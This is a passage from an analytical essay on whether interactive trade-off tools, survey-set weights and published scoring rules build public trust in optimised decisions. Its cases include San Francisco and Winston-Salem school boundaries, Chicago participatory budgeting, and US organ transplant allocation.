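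The 27,000 is probably the number of people the district invited to take the survey. The district has just over 50,000 students and surveyed only elementary and K-8 schools, so 27,000 replies would have meant that nearly everyone answered. Patel reports response rates from under 10% to almost 50% at individual schools. If 27,000 people were invited, only 23% of them (6,304) told the district how satisfied they were, which is within that range.

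Their average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), where 3 is neutral. INFORMS reports that a majority approved, which may be right but doesn't follow from this average. The average would also have been 3.26 if 42% had been very satisfied and 58% somewhat unsatisfied.

Satisfaction also differed by race. Pacific Islander families averaged 3.68, Asian families 3.41, white families 3.24, African American families 2.98 and American Indian or Alaskan Native families 2.90. When Patel corrected for differences in response rates between groups, one characteristic at a time, the overall average rose by at most 0.04. This makes it less likely that the mix of respondents distorted the result, but the correction can't account for differences between people who answered and people of the same race or school who didn't.

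The time a family got mattered far more than race:

| Start time the parent received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

One would expect this if people mostly judged the schedule by how it affected them. It fits the earlier prediction that only winners respond well, but can't confirm that prediction, because nobody varied how much parents knew.

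The survey apparently didn't measure trust. SFUSD (2022), the district's notice to families, describes a three-minute questionnaire about which of the three start times people preferred, how much start times mattered when they chose a school, and how well the new times were working. Researchers had no earlier survey to compare the answers with, and the district didn't ask families at ordinary high schools, whose children were supposed to benefit most.

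Several other differences could explain why San Francisco's new schedule survived and Boston's didn't:

- **The law:** California had ordered high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 by July 2022. Boston's committee was acting on its own policy.
- **The pandemic:** San Francisco's schools had not used their normal schedules for over a year. Boston's parents had jobs and childcare arranged around the existing times.
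- **The start times:** San Francisco allowed only three, the earliest of which was 7:50. In Boston some small children would have started at 7:15.
- **The city:** San Francisco has different families, schools and politics, and its officials could learn from Boston's mistakes.

State law may have mattered most, because San Francisco's officials could tell angry parents that the state required high schools to start later, while Boston's had to defend the change as their own idea.

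## What do interactive trade-off tools do for residents and officials?

San Francisco's officials explored thousands of school start-time schedules in a spreadsheet, while parents saw only the one that officials chose. Residents could use such a tool too, and might then find out why their school can't have the slot they want. Researchers have tried giving residents similar tools for school boundaries, city budgets and bus lanes. Most of their evidence comes from interviews and small workshops. Two studies asked people the same questions before and after using a tool, and only one of those asked about trust.

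### How a trade-off tool works

Suppose the town's council puts a trade-off tool on its website. In the simplest version, an analyst computes a list of timetables in advance, with the cost and number of late children for each. A resident sets filters, such as "at most $12 million", and the tool hides every timetable that breaks them. Filtering is instant, but nobody can find a timetable the analyst left out. If the list holds only A, B and C, the mother who wants Hill School to start at 8:40 won't see the $11.6 million timetable that allows it.

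A more ambitious version solves the problem live, with her wish as an extra constraint. It would find the $11.6 million timetable if the search ran to the end, but she would have to wait, and a search that stops early may return a worse timetable.

Either version can map the result and show one household's outcome beside the effect on everyone else. The mother could type in her address, ask for the earlier slot, and see how that would affect Park School and the rest of the town. An analyst could have sent her the same comparison in a letter, but with the tool she can get it in an evening and then try another request.

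### Why people find limits easier than weights

In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Mobin Jeloudar, Irene Lo and Katherine Mentzer describe helping San Francisco's school district draw school zones. Their impression from this work was that people there understood trade-offs much better as limits they could tighten or loosen than as weights they could tune. They didn't test the two methods against each other, but there are good reasons to believe they are right.

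Limits come in familiar units, as Jakob and Blume pointed out, and people can see why a limit has the effect it does. In the town, a resident who raised the charge per late child from $3,000 to $6,000 would double the importance of children's afternoons, but B would still win. Raising it by another $700 would suddenly switch the result to C. If she instead set a limit of 400 late children, that would rule out B, and she could see that this was because B sends 500 home late.

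People also may not know their requirements until they see an option that breaks one. In San Francisco, people struggled to list theirs in advance, partly because many depended on local geography. For example, a zone that straddles a motorway or a steep hill may look absurd on a map even if its statistics look fine.

### San Francisco's school zones

In December 2020 San Francisco's Board of Education voted to divide the city into zones, each containing several elementary schools. Families would choose among the ordinary programmes in their own zone, while language and special-education programmes would stay open to the whole city. The board wanted more diverse schools, shorter journeys and more predictable school assignments. It left the most contentious decision, where to draw the boundaries, for later.

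To find good boundaries, staff began with loose limits that some map could meet. One limit concerned the share of a zone's students who would have no seat there. Another concerned how far a zone's share of low-income students could differ from the district's. Staff tightened the limits until no map was feasible, then chose which one to loosen and searched in another direction. The last feasible map before each failure was roughly Pareto-optimal. The same procedure would work for the town's timetables:

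| Step | Limit on cost | Limit on late children | Timetables left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with loose limits | $13 million | 900 | A, B, C |
| Tighten the cost | $11 million | 900 | A, B |
| Tighten lateness | $11 million | 500 | B |
| Tighten lateness again | $11 million | 400 | None |
| Loosen the cost | $13 million | 400 | C |

A resident who did this would find both B and C, and would learn that she can't get below 400 late children for $11 million. She could also skip any stricter combination, such as $10.5 million and 300 late children, because it must fail too.

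The process in San Francisco produced 242 maps from 22 sets of limits and showed that larger zones are easier to balance. Staff could keep every zone's share of low-income students within 10 or 15 percentage points of the district's with six zones, but had to allow 22 or 26 points with 18 zones.

Staff then cut the 242 maps to 25. One person looked at all of them and removed those with impractical shapes or with zones divided by motorways, parks or hills. Staff scored the rest on ten measures, with diversity worth 50% of the total, predictability 30% and proximity 20%. They kept a map if its total was in the top quarter and it was in the top half for each of the three goals. Staff therefore used weights at the end of a process that had avoided them. If proximity had been worth 50%, they might well have kept a different set of maps. The paper's summary of results shows a selected map for only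 seven of the 22 sets of limits, and at most one for each, so staff seem to have made a further cut that the paper doesn't explain.

The limits applied to zones, but a balanced zone can contain very unbalanced schools once families have chosen among them. The researchers simulated those choices separately and found that, under the present system, 18.5% of Black, Latino and Pacific Islander students would attend schools with unusually many low-income students. One six-zone map cut this to 15.7%, but an 18-zone map raised it to 22.3%. The share of all children who got one of their top three choices fell from 87.9% to 80.4% with six zones and 74.9% with 18. Parents would probably care more about these figures than about the make-up of a zone, but they wouldn't see them while adjusting the limits.

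The team also built a prototype that lets people ask for changes in plain words. A language model turns each request into a constraint, and the solver draws a new map. Researchers no longer have to translate requests themselves, a step that had slowed the process. The solver can still be slow. The team's best method took about 11 minutes to draw a map with seven zones and 35 minutes for one with 14. The team has not yet tested the prototype with a broad range of people. A more serious worry is that the language model might turn a request into the wrong constraint, producing a plausible map that doesn't reflect what the person asked for. Showing users the constraint in plain English before solving would help them catch such errors.

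The results so far reflect only the preferences of district staff, although parent leaders and city agencies commented on sample maps at the start. Only a few staff who were good with data used the team's dashboard to choose maps. When a wider group of staff tried it, the vast majority found it too complicated, which the researchers attribute to providing too much information and too little introduction. The district has delayed the zones from 2024–25 to beyond 2026–27, so nobody knows yet whether families will accept boundaries drawn this way.

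### Showing parents the effect on other families

*BoundarEase* (Overney, Moe and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool designed for parents from the outset. The researchers worked with one of the 20 largest school districts in the United States, which was redrawing high-school boundaries in an area with about 10,000 families. The district consulted for 15 months on 18 proposals and received around 10,000 pieces of feedback. Even so, all 16 parents the researchers interviewed found the process cumbersome. Eight had trouble understanding the district's interactive map, and six felt that the district wasn't listening. Another parent later recalled getting more than 100 messages from strangers who couldn't use the map and wanted her to look up their addresses.

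On the researchers' website, BoundarEase, a parent enters her address and ranks the district's four priorities: a mix of family incomes in each school, short journeys, schools that are neither too full nor too empty, and keeping classmates together as they move up. The site converts her ranking into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, then shows her the school boundaries that an algorithm has drawn with those weights.

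Ranking four priorities is much easier than choosing four weights, but the designers then decide how much each rank counts. A parent who cares almost equally about her first two priorities gets the same weights as one who cares only about the first. Four priorities also allow only 24 rankings, so the site can use only 24 sets of weights.

For each priority, BoundarEase shows a parent how a plan would affect her family and, beside it, how it would affect the district. For example, she sees her child's new travel time and the number of students whose journeys would get longer. She can then rate the plan and comment on it, inserting any of these statistics with a click. Finally, she reads a short testimonial that a language model invented for the study, written as if by a student with different priorities.

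All 12 parents who tried the site thought it explained how new boundaries would affect their own and other families more clearly than the district had, and 11 thought the same about how well a plan served the four priorities. Several began, without prompting, to work out what a plan would do to families elsewhere, though this doesn't mean they would give something up for those families. Overney and colleagues also acknowledge that the site did little to help parents see how their own preferences could harm others.

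Parents had mixed reactions to the invented testimonial. Eight liked the idea of seeing another point of view, but some skipped it. One predicted that people would ignore it because they mostly want what is best for their own children, while another worried that it would sway impressionable readers. A single sympathetic story can be a form of lobbying, and two parents suggested adding more stories. Six parents found a chart of school crowding confusing or of little use. One objected that knowing 8% of students would have longer journeys isn't enough, since an extra half-hour matters far more than an extra five minutes.

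This study can't show whether the site changed trust. It had no comparison group, nobody measured trust before and after, and the parents were comparing a new website with a long and bitter process they had just been through. Some found it encouraging that the district was considering such a tool. Another still said that the district "pretends that they care" and then does what it wants. Clearer maps would give her little reason to change her mind, because she was complaining about what the district does with people's comments.

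### What Chicago's experts would show voters

People who run public consultations disagree about how much of this information builds trust. Kale, Liu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 policy workers and academics for *What Can Interactive Visualization do for Participatory Budgeting in Chicago?* In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Some of Chicago's 50 wards, or council districts, use it to allocate up to $1.5 million a year, although the ward's elected representative has the final say. Voters choose projects directly rather than through an optimisation program, but they also have to fit competing goals into a budget.

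The interviewees tried a prototype in which they ranked some projects, divided $1 million among them by drawing bars on a chart, and then revised the bars after seeing each project's estimated cost marked as a line. One liked how concretely the chart showed him the budget limit, because raising one bar meant he couldn't raise others. But the cost lines distracted him from what he wanted. Once they appeared, he started clicking a button that filled each bar up to its line, and he said that his priorities "just went out the window".

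A final page displayed simulated votes and the characteristics of the voters. The interviews led Kale and colleagues to conclude that transparency is necessary for trust but not sufficient, and some interviewees feared that it could feed mistrust. They disagreed about what to show:

| Disclosure | Why some wanted it | Why some worried |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated project costs | Residents learn what is affordable, especially if they can see where the estimates come from | High costs may look like corruption or waste |
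| How neighbours voted | It may lead to new ideas or more generous voting | Little objection, though Kale and colleagues want research on whether early results sway later voters |
| Voters' race, age, income and education | Residents can judge whether the vote represents the ward, and officials can spend more fairly | It may expose low turnout, divide people into camps or make them doubt that the vote is anonymous |
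| Which projects the city completed | Residents can see whether their votes counted | Some cities don't keep track |

These are the opinions of professionals. The researchers struggled to arrange focus groups with residents. Officials who run a programme may also be too quick to see danger in figures that make it look bad. Low turnout, for instance, gives residents good reason to put less weight on the result.

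The last disclosure in the table, the results of the decision, seems the most useful for trust. Trade-off tools usually leave it out because they cover only the period before the decision. The town could add it by reporting, a year later, how many children got home late under timetable B and what the buses cost.

Several interviewees also said the page of simulated votes was too much to take in, and five wanted a guided account of the main points instead of a dashboard to explore. San Francisco's staff had similar trouble. The council could start with a short comparison of A, B and C, and provide the full list of timetables for anyone who wants it.

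### Attitudes before and after using a tool

Stewart (2017) tested an interactive public-transport tool called CoAXs with focus groups to find out how people learn from one another in planning workshops. *Interactive mapping for public transit planning* (Stewart and Zegras, 2022) then measured how people's attitudes changed when they used such a map. In four workshops in Greater Boston, participants moved sliders to speed up buses on five routes, and the map updated in about 20 seconds. Half the groups saw how many jobs a person could reach from a chosen place, while the others saw how long a chosen trip would take.

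Of the 33 people who completed both surveys, 30 agreed that the tool helped them imagine what travel is like for others. Average enthusiasm for the bus project barely changed. Seventeen people became more enthusiastic, 11 became less so and five didn't change.

Stewart and Zegras had not expected so many people to lose enthusiasm, and suggest that the map may have been at fault. It assumed that buses run on time, although a bus lane is meant largely to prevent delays. Participants who knew how late the buses were could see that the baseline travel times were wrong, and then saw the improvements move a boundary by only a block or two. The introductory talk may also have raised their hopes too high, and one participant said afterwards that he or she had probably overestimated the benefits. The tool would have misled people in the first case and corrected them in the second, but a survey of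 enthusiasm would show the same drop either way. The workshops also had no group that discussed the project without a tool, and they measured support for a project rather than trust in a public body.

Afonso, Mohr and Powell tested trust more directly in *Citizen Engagement Tools*. They used a budget simulator, a website where people raise or cut taxes and spending and see whether the budget balances. They randomly assigned university students to four groups. One group didn't use the simulator, and the other three started with a balanced budget, a 5% surplus or a 5% deficit. Everyone answered questions about trust in government before and after. Neither using the simulator nor its starting point had a statistically significant effect on trust.

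This is better evidence than the interviews because it has a comparison group and a baseline measure of trust. But the students weren't told whose budget they were balancing. The researchers had removed the name of the nearby local government that supplied the figures, because it worried that a pretend deficit would damage its reputation. The students' choices also couldn't affect anyone's taxes. The fourth prediction set out earlier, that disclosure does nothing when people can't influence the result, would therefore also lead us to expect no effect here. Afonso and colleagues go too far in concluding that starting with a deficit won't influence trust, since failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there isn't one.

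### Who decides what appears on the screen

The same experiment supports the common objection that designers of trade-off tools can steer people without telling them what to choose. Students who started with a balanced budget tended to leave taxes alone. Those who started with a surplus tended to cut taxes, and those who started with a deficit kept or raised them and made deeper cuts to services such as the police. A council that wanted support for lower taxes could therefore start everyone with a surplus.

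Any starting budget in a simulator may influence what people do. Students who began with a deficit changed more items but were less likely to finish. Dille, who summarises research on these simulators for local officials, suggests that a balanced budget may look complete and discourage people from changing anything. *More than a wink and a nudge* finds that the large surpluses people leave at the end of a simulation seem to come from mistakes, so officials could misread them as a public demand to save money.

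An optimisation tool requires its designers to make even more choices before anyone logs in. San Francisco's researchers built each zone around a popular school. They explored 90 sets of these schools with district staff, but the solver couldn't consider zones built around any others. BoundarEase's designers made a first choice count nearly three times as much as a second. The Boston bus map used timetables instead of real journey times, and few users would notice any of these choices.

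Still, residents can learn more from a tool with a biased selection of options than from a council that announces a single plan. The town could reduce the bias by publishing how it chose the options and inviting the plan's opponents to add some of their own. It could also rerun the search when a resident asks for a timetable that isn't on the list. To find out how much the starting point matters, it could start some residents at A and others at C, as Afonso and colleagues did with budgets. If the two groups chose very different timetables, officials would know not to treat either group's answers as what residents want.

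### Few people use these tools

Even an unbiased tool may attract few users. *CONSENSUS Project* (Tserpes, 2015) describes an online game in which players ranked the goals of biofuel or transport policy and then looked for the policy that best served their ranking. In two months 53 people played it, although the organisers had invited more than 300 through mailing lists and social media. Most played only a few times. Players understood the ranking at once but found it hard to compare policies on a chart, the step meant to teach them about the trade-offs.

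A dull game with nothing at stake is a weak test of residents' interest, but turnout can be low even when residents decide how to spend real public money. Between 0.23% and 2.28% of people in each participating Chicago ward have taken part in its budget votes.

People who try new tools are often those who were already involved. The bus workshop participants came from one advocacy organisation and had attended an average of 12 planning meetings in the previous year. Nine of the 12 parents who tested BoundarEase had been active in the boundary dispute, and eight lived in better-off areas. Overney and colleagues warn that the site could become a "power tool" for such parents. Some had spent many hours analysing the district's plans, and could spend that time lobbying the school board if a website did the analysis for them.

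Chicago's budget votes have drawn a larger proportion of people from marginalised groups than local elections do, particularly when organisers went out to meet residents and brought mobile voting with them. Several of the city's experts expected online voters to be younger, whiter, richer and better educated than the population, but this record suggests that they needn't be. For a council with a limited budget, paying someone to take a tablet to school gates and community centres may do more good than improving the website.

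A tool can also help people who never use it. One parent in the BoundarEase study worked full time and relied on the president of her parent-teacher association for news. A good tool could help that president give other parents better information, though she would still choose what to pass on.

The council could write to residents who hadn't used the tool about what its users had asked for and what the council had changed as a result. *Does Citizen Participation in Budget Allocation Pay?* (2022), an experiment in Buenos Aires, suggests the effect might be small. Giving people detailed information about how citizens had taken part in the city's budget and what had come of it only marginally changed their trust and their opinion of the government's performance. The effects were larger among people who had started with a poor view of the local government.

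## Can the people affected set the weights?

A public body can survey residents and use their answers to set the weights in its objective. Thousands will answer a survey, while few may use a trade-off tool. Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools (WS/FCS), a district of about 50,000 students in North Carolina, set weights this way when it redrew its attendance boundaries. The US organ transplant system did something similar for donated lungs. Most of the evidence comes from case studies and computer experiments, and very little of it measures trust in a public body.

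### What Winston-Salem asked

In October 2023 the district won a federal grant of nearly $1 million from the Fostering Diverse Schools programme. The district wanted to make school transport more efficient and to mix richer and poorer students more evenly. The boundaries dated from 1993, according to WS Chronicle's *WS/FCS requesting feedback on proposed residential zones* (2025). Clemmons Courier's *School system presents redistricting plans, sets dates for community feedback sessions* (2025) reports that officials classed 56 schools, about 70% of the total, as economically segregated with high concentrations of poverty.

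More than 10,000 people took part in the first consultation, mostly between April and December 2024, and over 8,400 of them answered a survey. One question asked people to rank six considerations for deciding which school a student should attend. Guan and colleagues, who built the district's model, used the survey to weight three of them.

| What people could rank | What the team did with it |
|---|---|
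| A school close to home | Made it a goal, with a weight from the survey |
| Social and economic diversity | Made it a goal, with a weight from the survey |
| Moving up with most of the same classmates | Made it a goal, with a weight from the survey |
| A school that isn't too full or too empty | Set limits on each school's enrolment |
| The school's academic performance grade | Left it out |
| Special programmes and activities | Left it out |

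The third goal concerns feeder patterns, meaning which elementary schools lead to which middle and high schools. The team also added a goal of its own, compact boundaries.

Academic performance received the most first-place rankings, but the team left it and special programmes out of the model because including them might imply that they were permanent features of a school. A district can move programmes and improve schools, and a school may change when different families attend it. People often mentioned school safety in their comments, but the team had not offered it as an option because people have sometimes used the word as code for racial preferences. The team left safety out of the model for much the same reasons as performance and programmes, and also because it had no standard data to measure safety.

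### From rankings to weights

Each school got its own weights, based on the answers of people connected with it. For each person, the team looked only at the order of the three goals it had kept. It then counted how many people put each goal first and corrected the result for race, because more than half of the responses came from white people in a district where about a third of students are white. For one school and one goal, the formula is:

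weight = sum over racial groups of (group's share of the school's students) × (share of that group's respondents who put the goal first)

Suppose 30% of the respondents at a school are Black, but 50% of its students are. Suppose also that 60% of the Black respondents and 40% of the others rank distance first. Without correction, the weight on distance would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. Correcting the responses to match each group's share of students makes it 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50.

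The correction can't make the survey fully representative. The team wanted to correct for income, since the project was about economic integration, but had no figures on family incomes. As with San Francisco's survey, people who replied may also differ from people of the same race who didn't.

Counting first places also loses information. Suppose a mother ranks academic performance first, special programmes second, crowding third and distance fourth, with diversity and classmates last. Once the team drops the considerations it isn't weighting, distance is at the top of her list, so she counts as much towards its weight as a father who ranked it first out of all six.

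The effect of a weight depends on the units of its goal, so the team first rescaled the goals. It ran a separate search for each goal, measured how much the search changed that goal's value, and used the result to put all the goals on a comparable scale. Residents had no say in the rescaling, though it affects the balance between goals as much as the weights do.

### How much the survey changed the maps

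Guan and colleagues tested the survey's influence by running the search 30 times with the survey weights and 30 times with equal weights. They also ran searches with a single goal. The table shows segregation between poorer students and the rest on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete separation).

| | Existing boundaries | Integration only | Equal weights | Survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
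| Average drive to elementary school (miles) | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Average drive to middle school (miles) | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.07 | 3.08 |
| Segregation, elementary schools | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Segregation, middle schools | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Segregation, high schools | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Feeder splits after elementary school | 59 | 105 | 63 | 65 |
| Students rezoned | – | 24% | 17% | 17% |

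The last two columns are almost identical. District averages could hide differences between schools, so Guan and colleagues also checked whether schools whose respondents cared more about a goal did better on it. They found no statistically significant relationship for any of the three goals.

Geography may explain part of this. People at schools with many poor students often gave integration the highest priority, but many of those schools are next to one another in the city centre. A boundary change there mostly swaps poor students for other poor students, unless children travel further than the model allows. Guan and colleagues call the small change these schools would see an enduring unfairness.

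They also warn, reasonably, against concluding that community input doesn't matter, since survey weights might have more effect in another district or under looser limits. But Winston-Salem parents would have been mostly wrong to think their rankings had shaped the map.

### Whether residents set the objective

Decisions by the team and district staff had more visible effects. One staff member asked whether the maps could improve integration and travel without splitting up more classmates, and the team added that as a constraint. Conversations with the district also led to a rule that no school could become substantially more segregated. The team's first definition of a poor student covered about 40% of students but missed some rural areas with many low-income white families. A broader definition covered about 50% and came closer to what district leaders expected.

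Guan and colleagues call their framework "community-driven" and count district staff as part of the community. "Community-informed", a term they also use, is more accurate. Residents influenced the balance between three goals, but the team chose those goals and left out the consideration residents most often ranked first.

The team was probably right to leave out school grades, but for a stronger reason than the ones it gave. Moving a boundary changes which children attend a poorly graded school, but some children still have to go there. An objective that rewarded good grades would tend to fill the highly rated schools, which would still leave the choice of who got the remaining places. Residents who ranked academic performance first wanted better schools, and moving boundaries can't directly provide them.

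Still, residents who rank a goal and then see it left out may think the survey was for show. The district could have asked only about goals it was prepared to use, or sent residents the full results and explained why it left some goals out.

### From three maps to one

In February 2025 the district published three draft maps and a website where people could enter an address and see what would change. According to WS/FCS, map A was best for economic diversity, map B was slightly less diverse but had better bus routes and steadier feeder patterns, and map C was even less diverse but had slightly more efficient transport. Map A was close to the result of the integration-only search. Maps B and C used the survey weights, but B allowed longer journeys.

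This was an unusually full disclosure of alternatives, but some residents felt it gave them no real choice. People from one neighbourhood complained in a petition, *Constitutional Rights Implication and Impacts of Proposed Rezoning for Lochurst*, that all three maps moved nearly all of them to the same low-performing schools. They said that for the first two days the feedback form made anyone who opposed every map choose "no preference". They also objected that the district had not properly disclosed its metrics and data, and had told them to review maps "produced by an algorithm". The petition is one-sided, and the district had published how the maps compared on its main goals. But the petitioners' first concern was the quality of their children's schools, which the model did not include.

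Guan and colleagues report over 4,000 responses to the drafts within several weeks. Some led to visible changes. WS/FCS said that its first revisions moved parts of the village of Clemmons back to their existing middle and high schools because families there faced much longer drives. Another change reunited a neighbourhood that the draft had split. A specific complaint about a street could therefore change a boundary, even though thousands of rankings had no measurable effect.

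Comments can be as unrepresentative as Boston's protests may have been, while the survey weights at least corrected for race. A council that gives detailed comments more influence than a survey may listen mostly to the families who are best at arguing their case.

In June 2025 the district replaced the drafts with a single map. Project co-leader Frank Pantano said the district was "scaling back the scope of the changes" to concentrate on efficiency and saving money (Clemmons Courier, *WS/FCS hosting second round of feedback sessions for redistricting*, 2025). The new map rezoned about 12% of students, which the district's chief equity officer said minimised disruption (Diaz, *WS/FCS to seek feedback on revised residential boundary changes next week*, 2025).

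The school board adopted new boundaries on 12 May 2026 by six votes to three. Diaz reports in *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year* that some members doubted whether the district could manage the change while recovering from a financial crisis. Pantano replied that the existing boundaries required extra routes and drivers. The plan rezones 11.7% of student addresses from the 2027–28 school year, and the district intends to review its boundaries at least every five years.

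### What remained of the integration goal

According to WS/FCS's *Board of Education Wrap-Up* for November 2025, the maps would save an average of 1.19 miles per bus route, cut feeder splits by 31% and improve socioeconomic diversity by 5.1%. The district does not define the diversity figure in that document. If it means the average fall in segregation across all students, it can be compared with the computer experiments, in which the survey-weighted map would have reduced segregation by about 5% and the integration-only map by about 16%. On that interpretation, the adopted plan would reduce segregation by roughly a third as much as the integration-only map, while rezoning half as many students.

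The 5.1% could also mean something quite different, and the feeder-split figure is a reason to be careful with it. When Guan and colleagues searched only for the fewest splits, the best possible map under their limits reduced splits by 28%. The district reports a bigger reduction from a plan with several goals, so it must have counted splits differently or drawn its map under different limits, and residents would need the definitions to know which.

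The district also changed how it described its purpose. Diversity came first in the grant's name, and early announcements cited research on the benefits of mixed schools. By the time of the vote, WS/FCS's *Board of Education Wrap-Up* quoted Pantano describing the change as "necessary maintenance on out-of-date boundaries". He had made this practical case from the beginning, so only the emphasis had changed. That shift may have made the plan acceptable to six board members.

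Integration could be weaker in practice than on the map. Montgomery (2026), in *WS/FCS boundary notices bring school and transportation decisions for families*, explains that families whose address is rezoned can keep their current school if they apply by 1 November 2026, but they must provide their own transport. That is easier for a family with two cars and flexible working hours. Political change may also affect the plan before the boundaries take effect. Diaz (2026), in *Major turnover in store for WS/FCS school board*, reports that seven new members join the board in December 2026.

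Public participation had mixed results here. The district changed its plans after people objected, and the result survived a vote, unlike Boston's start times. But those who most wanted integration got little of it. The district says it heard from more than 18,200 people, but that figure doesn't measure whether they trusted the district more afterwards.

### Stories instead of statistics

The district also tried to show residents what others had told it. StoryBuilder, described in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used language models to turn survey answers and recorded discussions into short first-person stories. Each story combined several people's experiences as if they had happened to one parent, student or staff member, and linked to the original comments.

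The researchers started with 2,480 comments about personal experiences and used models to write 190 stories. Human reviewers dropped 66, edited 44 and kept 80 unchanged. The remaining 124 appeared next to the draft maps on a website called StorySharer. Seven of the nine authors disclose that they worked for the district or had been consultants to it.

The links were meant to let readers check the stories, but when the researchers rated 20 stories, they judged the citations correct only 55% of the time. They still found nearly all the stories readable and believable. In a public consultation, a convincing story with a faulty source could misrepresent what residents said.

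The site recorded 2,183 sessions between February and May 2025. Refreshing the page started a new session, so some people probably account for several. Visitors went beyond the first page in only 550 sessions and opened a citation in 194. They used the Spanish version in just 16, although nearly a third of the district's students are Hispanic.

Overney and colleagues also interviewed 21 community members. Seventeen found at least some of the material authentic, but eight had doubts, and one objected that the team had "created an avatar parent". Most accepted the use of AI to sort the many comments, especially once they knew that people had checked the results. Interviewees' opinions of the consultation usually matched their opinions of rezoning. Three strong critics of the project made 85% of the negative remarks about the process, and one compared it to throwing people's complaints in a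 closet and shutting the door. Stories were unlikely to satisfy her because she wanted the district to act on her complaint.

A controlled experiment then tested different ways of writing the stories. The researchers recruited 200 parents from across the United States and analysed the answers of 198. Each parent read four pieces about rezoning, two in favour and two against. The researchers randomly varied whether the pieces consisted mainly of experiences, mainly of opinions, of both, or of lightly edited comments from real residents.

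| Average rating out of 5 | Mainly experiences | Mainly opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the perspective | 3.72 | 3.29 |
| Trust in the voices in the story | 3.64 | 3.26 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The mixed stories, the kind the district had published, also earned more respect than opinions did (3.77), but not clearly more trust. No version significantly affected whether people changed their position on rezoning or thought more about the wider community.

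The experiment measured trust between people. Parents were asked how much they trusted the voices in a story, not how much they trusted a school district or its algorithm, and most of them would have had no connection with Winston-Salem. The experiment suggests that a council reporting on a consultation should include what happened to people as well as what they think. It gives no reason to expect that residents will then trust the council. A father could come to respect his neighbours' reasons and still think that officials had ignored them all.

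### A published score for lungs

Transplant patients have far more at stake. More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, and the rules that rank them are public. Since March 2023 the national transplant network has ranked lung patients by a points score, under a system called continuous distribution. Each part of the score has a published maximum:

| Part of the score | Maximum points |
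|---|---|
| Urgency: how likely the patient is to die while waiting | 25 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 |
| Access: being a child, or having once donated an organ | 25 |
| Biological disadvantages, such as a rare match or short height | 15 |
| Ease of getting the organ to the patient | 10 |

The maximum points for each factor work as weights. Take two invented patients, Maria and John, who differ only in urgency and expected survival, each worth up to 25 points. Maria gets 80% of the points for urgency and 40% for survival, so she scores 20 + 10 = 30. John gets 40% and 70%, so he scores 10 + 17.5 = 27.5 and ranks below her. If the maximums were 20 for urgency and 30 for survival, John would rank higher, with 29 points to Maria's 28. Either patient could work this out, but a parent could do much less with Winston-Salem's weights.

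The network invited patients, clinicians and other members of the public to help set the points by comparing goals in pairs. This method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns the comparisons into weights. For example, if urgency and distance are the only goals and someone says urgency matters three times as much, the weights are 0.75 for urgency and 0.25 for distance. The network's committee treated the answers as advice and made the final choice itself.

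Researchers at MIT, including Dimitris Bertsimas, Theodore Papalexopoulos and Nikolaos Trichakis, worked with the network to show the committee the effects of different weights. The official simulator was slow, so they approximated it with machine learning to estimate the results of many possible scores and plot the trade-offs between goals. Optimisation helped to design the rule, but it doesn't run each time a lung becomes available. In earlier work on kidneys, Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Trichakis found a points system that satisfied the same fairness limits as a proposed national policy and gained 8% more years of life in simulations. A committee that relied only on a public vote on weights could have missed such an improvement.

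### Asking about results instead of weights

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that it would be better to ask people which results they want and have a computer find the rule that produces them. Exercises like the one for lungs ask people which patients or characteristics should get priority, but people can't easily predict what a scoring rule will do across thousands of transplants. Someone who wants fewer deaths might favour urgent patients without knowing whether a higher weight on urgency would reduce deaths.

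For heart transplants, the researchers asked each participant to compare pairs of hypothetical results, such as one with fewer deaths on the waiting list and another with better survival after surgery. A program chose each question based on earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person. The researchers then combined everyone's preferences into one objective and searched for a policy that scored well on it.

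The optimised policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, against 66% for the current policy. This comparison is biased towards the optimised policy, because the current one was never designed to maximise that objective. The optimised policy also did better on nearly every goal taken separately, which is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on how participants weighted the goals. These are still computer results, and the study measured agreement with people's stated values rather than trust.

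Winston-Salem could have asked its residents about results too. Its integration-only search would have cut middle-school segregation from 0.57 to 0.41, with an average drive of 3.4 miles. The survey-weighted search would have cut it only to 0.53, with an average drive of 3.1 miles. Parents could have said whether the additional integration was worth an extra 0.3 miles of driving. Officials would have found those answers easier to interpret correctly than a ranking of "diversity" and "close to home".

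### Kidneys, and whether people follow the rules

In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how the network spent about ten years rewriting its rules for kidneys. An early proposal would have given great weight to the years of life each transplant was likely to add. That would have favoured younger patients, and many people objected that it was unfair to older ones. The compromise that took effect in December 2014 matched the top 20% of kidneys with the 20% of patients expected to benefit from them longest, and relied much more on waiting time for everyone else.

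Robinson credits the network with holding public meetings, explaining its proposals, publishing forecasts of who would gain and lose, and checking the results afterwards. He also shows that participating took so much time and expertise that professionals had an advantage over most patients. His book is a history of one decision, so it can't establish that openness made the rules more trusted. It does show that people changed the goal itself, which respondents to Winston-Salem's survey couldn't do.

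The network has also been working on a points score for kidneys like the one for lungs, but the change seems to be unfinished. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) cites a government page from December 2025 that listed it among current policy issues. In October 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues named lungs as the organ already allocated under the system and hearts as one under consideration.

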